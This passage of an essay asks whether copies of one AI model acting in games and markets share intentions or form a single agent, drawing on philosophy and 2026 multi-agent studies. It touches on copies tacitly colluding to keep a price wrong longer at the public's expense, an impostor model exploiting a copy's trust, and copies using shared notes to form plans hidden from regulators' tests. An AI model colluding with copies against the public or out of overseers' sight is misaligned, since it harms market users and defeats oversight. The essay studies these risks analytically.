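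Gold and Sugden based their account on reasoning because they thought other theories counted too many cases as acting together. In one of their examples, two people repeatedly compete for something valuable, and by custom one demands all of it and the other backs down. Each correctly predicts what the other will do and responds as well as they can, but they aren't cooperating. Gold and Sugden argue that the core of Bratman's theory doesn't clearly exclude this case. They say his conditions about helping and responding do exclude it, but rely on an informal idea of cooperation, which the theory was supposed to explain. The objection is especially relevant to copies because they can predict one another unusually well and could settle into such patterns without any shared aim.

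It is also unclear how one person can intend a shared activity. David Velleman pointed out that people can intend only what they think is theirs to settle, and neither of two friends can settle alone that they will have dinner together. The superrational copy seems to avoid this problem by reasoning as if its own choice decided for both copies. But that leaves its partner without a separate say, which is part of what makes an activity shared.

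Some accounts set a lower bar for collective intention. According to the abstract of *On collective intentions*, such an intention aims only at causing one's own action, but its content "stipulates its mirroring in other minds". A superrational copy's reasoning, "whatever I choose, they choose", is similar, but the copy only expects the mirroring and doesn't make it part of its intention. Searle went further and allowed a person to have a collective intention alone. For example, someone who hallucinates a helper can intend that "we" push a stalled car. By that standard, a copy that framed its plan as "we will buy gradually" might have a collective intention, whatever the others were doing.

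Matching intentions of this kind may still not amount to acting together. In *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, Ludwig (2007) imagines three inmates of institutions far apart who each dream that an angel has ordered them to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners they will never meet. They escape, plant explosives on different parts of the bridge, and by coincidence set them off at the same time. Ludwig judges that they did not intentionally destroy the bridge together, although each intended to destroy it with others.

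Copies with the same prompt are in a better position than the inmates because their training makes their plans match, and a copy that knows it is dealing with other copies has good grounds for expecting them to do their part. Ludwig's example doesn't show whether such grounds could replace contact.

*Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) suggests that a shared intention could start from a mistaken belief. If two people wrongly think they share an intention, and hold themselves to what it would require, the intention may become real enough to shape what they do. Copies falsely told in their prompt that they have a pact might become partners this way, but only if they then adjusted to one another and helped when something went wrong, rather than merely predicting each other's choices.

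### Playing against copies of oneself

Two studies from August 2026 tested how models play when they know, or think, that the other player is like them. The first, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), ran about 53,000 games in which copies of a model each made a single choice without communicating. The prompt told each copy that the other players ran on the same model and, in the two-player games, to maximise its own reward. The study scored the copies' total earnings from −1, the worst possible joint result, to 1, the best. A score of 0 meant they earned as much as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

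In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. Scores varied widely among eleven smaller open models. Several did well in games that reward both players for making the same choice, but scored below −0.5 in games that reward them for choosing differently. Identical reasoning helps two copies make the same choice, but gives them no obvious way to decide which one should choose differently.

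Only the small models played in teams, because running the two leading ones would have cost too much. Two teams of two or three copies faced each other, and most models scored below 0 in several types of game. When there were three possible actions instead of two, nearly all the scores were close to 0 or negative. The results therefore show only that small models coordinate poorly in teams.

Copies can score highly without exploiting their similarity. Gold and Sugden describe a game in which two players each get 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so players who both choose "high" do better than they would in the worse equilibrium. In an experiment with neutral labels, 54 of 56 students chose the better option. Every model in Sinishaw and colleagues' study had the information that it faced copies, so the study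 can't show how much that information contributed to the scores.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) varied what nine models knew in a prisoner's dilemma by giving them a score, from 0 to 100%, for how similar the other player was to them. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%.

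The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100%, typically reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and it never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. These percentages are rough because each decision was sampled only ten times.

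The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated mostly considered what they should do individually. Another model searched the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The player's own payoff mattered in every setting, and arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Appeals to the players' total welfare were rare. By Gold and Sugden's test, this looks like individual reasoning with a good forecast rather than a collective intention.

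Models may reason this way more often as they improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

The source of the similarity score also mattered little. In tests with five of the models, the choice of questions used to calculate the score had little or no effect on cooperation, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated in some trials when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated it as highly similar to their own. Much of the cooperation was therefore a response to the suggestion of similarity, whether or not the players were alike.

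### From two players to a market

Neither study included a price, an asset or private information. The players saw every payoff in advance and had some description of the other players, whereas a trader on an exchange usually doesn't know the payoffs or who is on the other side of the trade.

Markets also have many more than two traders. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, similarity did much less for cooperation in a game with several players. Their theory gives one reason to expect this. Suppose each player believes that any other player would copy a change of strategy with probability b. In a game with n players, an equilibrium can then fall short of the best outcome in which everyone acts alike by as much as

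R × (1 − b^(n−1)),

where R is the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With b at 95%, the possible shortfall is 5% of R for two players, 37% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. This is a worst case, and Kundu and colleagues show that many games do better.

Cooperation between copies may also be bad for everyone else. In the example of the two copies with good news, the copies earn more by buying gradually because the price stays wrong for longer. If they rushed to buy, people who rely on the price would learn the news sooner. Both studies counted cooperation as a success because nobody outside their games depended on the result. A market of copies that played these games perfectly could be less useful to the public than a market of copies that never noticed they were alike.

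Such cooperation would be easy to abuse if copies trusted claims of similarity they couldn't check. A trader running on a different model could pose as a copy and rush while the real copy held back. The impostor would then earn $4,000 and the copy $1,000.

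## Whether a market of copies is one agent

People can act together without forming a new agent. Workers who go on strike share a plan and perhaps an intention, but List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that the workers are the only agents involved. A firm is different, because economists explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and a goal to the firm itself. A market of copies might resemble a firm, a group of strikers or neither.

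List and his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. Their starting example is a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, and does so again if somebody knocks one back over. An agent may sometimes fail, but its states have to be consistent enough for it to correct most failures.

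A market's price somewhat resembles a belief, since it changes in response to events such as a mine flooding. A goal for the market as a whole is harder to identify, because each copy pursues its own owner's profit and an accurate price is a by-product.

List believes group agents are real because social scientists cannot explain what some groups do without attributing goals to them. He accepts that members of such a group may disagree deeply. A company with a divided board can still be an agent, so the owners' conflicting interests do not settle whether a market of copies is one agent.

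### Three judges and three copies

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant's confession was forced.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
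| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each of the three judges is consistent, but a majority rejects each of the two grounds for a retrial and a majority still favours one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The court can avoid it by voting only on the grounds and basing its decision on those votes. It then refuses the retrial, although two of the three judges favour one. Pettit argues from such cases that a group can have a mind of its own, because its view can differ from that of most of its members.

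Three copies that read the same file will usually give the same answers, so the majority is as consistent as any one of them. Random sampling can still make the majority's answers contradict each other. If each copy answers yes to each question a third of the time, with every answer independent of the others, this happens in 13% of cases, the highest possible rate for independent answers. If each answers yes 5% of the time, the rate is 1.2%.

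The copies get this consistency from the model, and the group does nothing to maintain it. If the model reasons badly about confessions, all three copies will agree on the wrong answer and no procedure will catch it. If the copies read different files, their votes can split exactly as the judges' did, with the same inconsistent result. Pettit's argument for a group mind also loses its force when the copies agree, because the group then has no view that differs from its members'.

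Consistent prices are not evidence of a group mind either. Suppose a market trades a contract on each of the three questions, and each price is the average of the judges' answers, counting yes as $1 and no as $0. The prices are 33, 33 and 67 cents, which are consistent because no judge thinks that both grounds apply. The contradiction came from turning a divided opinion into a yes or a no, and averaging the answers avoids that step.

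### Ways of being the same AI

Copies in different owners' accounts have less in common than copies that trade for one fund:

| What two copies may share | Accounts with different owners | One fund's trading team |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions | Often similar | Usually similar |
| Memory of past trades | No | Yes, if the fund keeps common notes |
| Gains and losses | No | Yes |

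Training doesn't necessarily give copies a common interest. A developer could have one model play both buyer and seller and reward each role only for its own profit. The model would then learn to bargain against itself.

*The Pando Problem*, an online essay about what counts as an individual AI, is named after an aspen grove in Utah. Pando has about 47,000 trunks that share the same genes and grow from one root system. Someone can cut down one trunk without bringing down the others, yet biologists can also treat the grove as a single organism. The essay describes a similar ambiguity in AI, where the individual could be one conversation, a model, a series of updated models, or a character that could run on several models.

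Copies of a model that run in different people's accounts have the same weights but no shared memory. A fund's copies that read and write the same notes are closer to being a single agent.

### One agent, a crowd or a policy

The argument for calling the market one distributed agent starts from how well each copy can predict the others. *The Pando Problem* illustrates this with an exercise in which readers hold a toothpick in each hand and make their hands fence. A real fight is difficult because the brain moving each hand knows what the other hand is about to do. Rivalry between copies might likewise be closer to coordination than to competition.

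But copies in separate accounts share only what training gave them, whereas hands share a brain's current information. Galanis's copies withheld facts from rivals with identical weights. The prediction also succeeds by forecasting each copy and adding up the results, so attributing a further goal to the market explains nothing more. List's argument requires a goal that the explanation needs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it plausible that AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated companies, but leaves open how far a group of identical language models can be more intelligent than its members.

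On the opposite view, the market is an ordinary crowd. The copies have separate budgets and no common memory, and one owner's gain is often another's loss. A firm can turn its members' disagreements into a decision, but an exchange only matches orders. This view describes the copies' interests well, but their judgements are not independent, so anyone who counts a thousand copies as a thousand separate opinions will trust the price far too much.

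A third possibility is that the copies all carry out the same policy, a rule that determines what to do in each situation, including how often to choose at random. The copies would then act alike because they apply the same rule, and the group itself would not be an agent.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) support this view mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as an agent if assuming that it pursues a goal correctly predicts how its joint behaviour changes after an intervention. In one simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the outcome by treating each country as an agent. When countries used median voting, the prediction error was 88.6% smaller than the error from assuming no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country,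 it was 9.3% larger. Whether it helped to treat a country as an agent therefore depended on how it combined its citizens' preferences.

Another proof shows that if no member's policy would change in response to changes in anyone else's policy or in the environment's rules, the group can be an agent only in a trivial sense. In that sense anything, even a stone, can count as an agent, because it can be said to pursue a goal that all outcomes satisfy equally. The proof assumes that the group-level description keeps all the information the group acts on, and that some change among the members could produce each change it describes.

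The theorem applies to copies if their weights are frozen and they never learn how the others trade. These copies still react to prices, but always by the same rule. The theorem does not apply to copies that study one another's strategies and revise their own.

### Removing, misleading and taxing a copy

A small market can show how to tell these possibilities apart. Ten copies each trade for a different owner. A share costs $50, and all ten copies correctly value it at $60. The price rises by $1 for every 100 shares bought and falls by $1 for every 100 sold, and the broker charges $1 per share for each trade. Each copy buys as long as one more share brings a profit. They stop at $59, when the fee equals the remaining gain, and hold 90 shares each.

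Suppose one copy drops out before trading begins. The other nine buy 100 shares each, which exactly replaces the missing orders, and the price reaches $59 as before. Every extra purchase makes money for the copy's owner, so nine strangers would have done the same. Filling in for a missing copy is evidence of a common goal only if the copies that do it give something up.

Misleading one copy is a better test. After all ten have bought, one of them believes a false report and sells its 90 shares. The price falls to $58.10, and the other nine, which know the report is false, buy ten shares each, which returns the price to $59. The misled copy's owner is $220.50 worse off than if it had kept the shares. The other owners gain $40.50 between them, and the broker collects $180 in fees.

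The nine copies could have warned the tenth, but they would have lost a bargain. A team maximizing total profit would have warned it, because the sale cost the ten owners $180 altogether. Copies that each serve their own owner have no reason to. An observer who watched only the price would see it return to $59 and might conclude that the market had corrected a failure, even though nobody had corrected the misled copy.

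Another test is to transfer $100 from one copy's account to another's, but let the first copy block the transfer for a $20 fee. If the first copy cares only about the group's total, it won't pay, because blocking the transfer leaves the group $20 poorer. If it works for its own owner, it will pay $20 to keep $100. A refusal to pay is harder to interpret, because the copy may care only about the total or may not care about gains at all. The warning test helps distinguish these cases, since a copy that cares about the total would also warn its misled partner.

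Acting in step is not enough to pass either test. A thousand thermostats of the same make may switch on at the same moment on a cold evening, but if one breaks, the others don't heat its house, and none of them responds if money is moved from one household's gas account to another's. The ten copies also bought in step and stopped at the same price, but they would let one copy sell at a loss.

A market of copies with different owners has many separate interests but only one policy. If two copies swapped contexts, each would receive the other's account, instructions, files and past trades. Apart from random sampling, each should then trade exactly as the other did, whereas two human traders who exchanged desks would bring their own judgement with them. If copies with the same weights instead worked for one fund, shared their notes and warned one another at a cost to their own accounts, there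 would be a good case for calling the fund's team a group agent.

### Nine requests for eight places

Experiments outside finance show how copies following one policy can fail as a group while each copy behaves sensibly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent a job that one of two servers had to process before a deadline. Server A had been down, but a shared record showed that it had just completed a job. In the last round, nine jobs remained. Server A could take six and server B could take two.

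Copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol sent all nine requests to A, so A completed six jobs and B completed none. One agent in charge of all nine requests could have sent two to B and had eight completed. Even a selfish copy would have done better to choose B, because with the other eight requests at A, it had a two-thirds chance of getting a place there and was certain of one at B.

The agents had instructions to complete only their own jobs and could not see one another's choices. At first they didn't know how many jobs remained, but giving Haiku this information changed nothing. Ezaki and colleagues could closely predict the average number of completed jobs by assuming that each copy chose independently with the same probabilities, as would happen if one policy were carried out many times.

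Giving each Sol copy a different random number, with no instruction about how to use it, raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25. In a similar test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 but usually did when it was higher. A single rule that responds to different inputs is enough to explain this apparent division of labour. When all nine copies received the same number, whole groups sometimes switched to B, and the average fell to 5.12. Haiku always chose A, whatever number it received.

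Riedl (2025) studied a similar problem in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 50 and they all propose 6, the total is 60. If they all then drop to 4, the total is 40, and they can keep alternating between too high and too low indefinitely.

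Riedl gave the copies in some groups different personas and told them to think about what the others might do. By his statistical measures, these copies settled into more stable and complementary roles, but their groups did not solve the puzzle significantly more often. A prompt can make copies act more like an integrated group without making the group more successful.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

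*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios to compare one copy of a model serving everybody with a separate copy serving each person. The arrangement mattered a great deal, which suggests that identical weights are not enough to make many copies one agent. Researchers' agents shared a computing budget, programmers' agents shared a queue for adding changes to software, patients' agents shared a clinic's calendar, and personal assistants arranged a group order or booking. The table shows the results for two models in the first three settings. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good, and the others are percentages of the best achievable value.

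| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did. The teams in these comparisons could send messages. When they could not, the teams sharing the computing budget achieved 7% of the best value with Opus and 2% with Sonnet.

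Having every request in one context explains only part of the single agent's advantage. In some clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. When Opus teams failed such a patient, one of the agents had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. The proportion of Sonnet agents that took any action also fell from 66% to 10% as teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen.

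The teams gained more from organisation than from having identical weights. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to get the most value from the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking raised the Opus teams' success to 95.3%. The leader gave the team something close to its own goal and a way to act on it, which List and Pettit's conditions require.

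A team that performs badly could still be one agent, just as a badly run firm is still a firm. The results do show that copies with separate users and contexts are not interchangeable with one copy that serves everybody. They are weaker evidence about markets, because no setting had a price. If users had been able to bid for the computing budget, the most urgent jobs might have gone first without a leader.

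### Responsibility for a failure and where to look for it

Suppose every copy misreads a routine announcement and the market crashes. If the market were an agent, it would be natural to hold it responsible, but a market has no money to pay damages and no board to dismiss. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability for them. A fund could accept liability for its whole team of copies, but nobody could do so for a market of copies used by unrelated parties.

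Robinhood's rule that customers bear the risk of every order suits an ordinary crowd of separate traders. It works well when one owner gives a reckless instruction. When the copies all make the same misreading, though, each owner may have placed a small, reasonable order on advice that had been good until then. Only the developer could have corrected the policy the copies share, which is a reason for it to bear some of the liability. An owner who told a copy to sell after any 10% loss would still be responsible for that choice.

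The same distinction affects where a regulator should look. In an ordinary crowd, the regulator has to examine traders one by one, because each may have a different fault. When the traders are copies with a common policy, testing one copy on many announcements can reveal a mistake that thousands of accounts are about to make, even if nothing in their individual trading records looks unusual. If the copies share notes or messages, the regulator also has to read those, because the copies could use them to form plans that no test of a single copy would reveal.

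Testing the model is still not enough to predict how a group of its copies will perform. Ezaki and colleagues gave groups of Sol copies either one common number or nine different ones. They used the same set of prompts overall and changed only which copies were grouped together, yet one arrangement completed 5.12 jobs on average and the other 7.25. An inspector who tested the model on every prompt would have found no difference between the two arrangements. To predict the gap in jobs completed, the inspector would have had to know which copies were reading the same thing at the same time.
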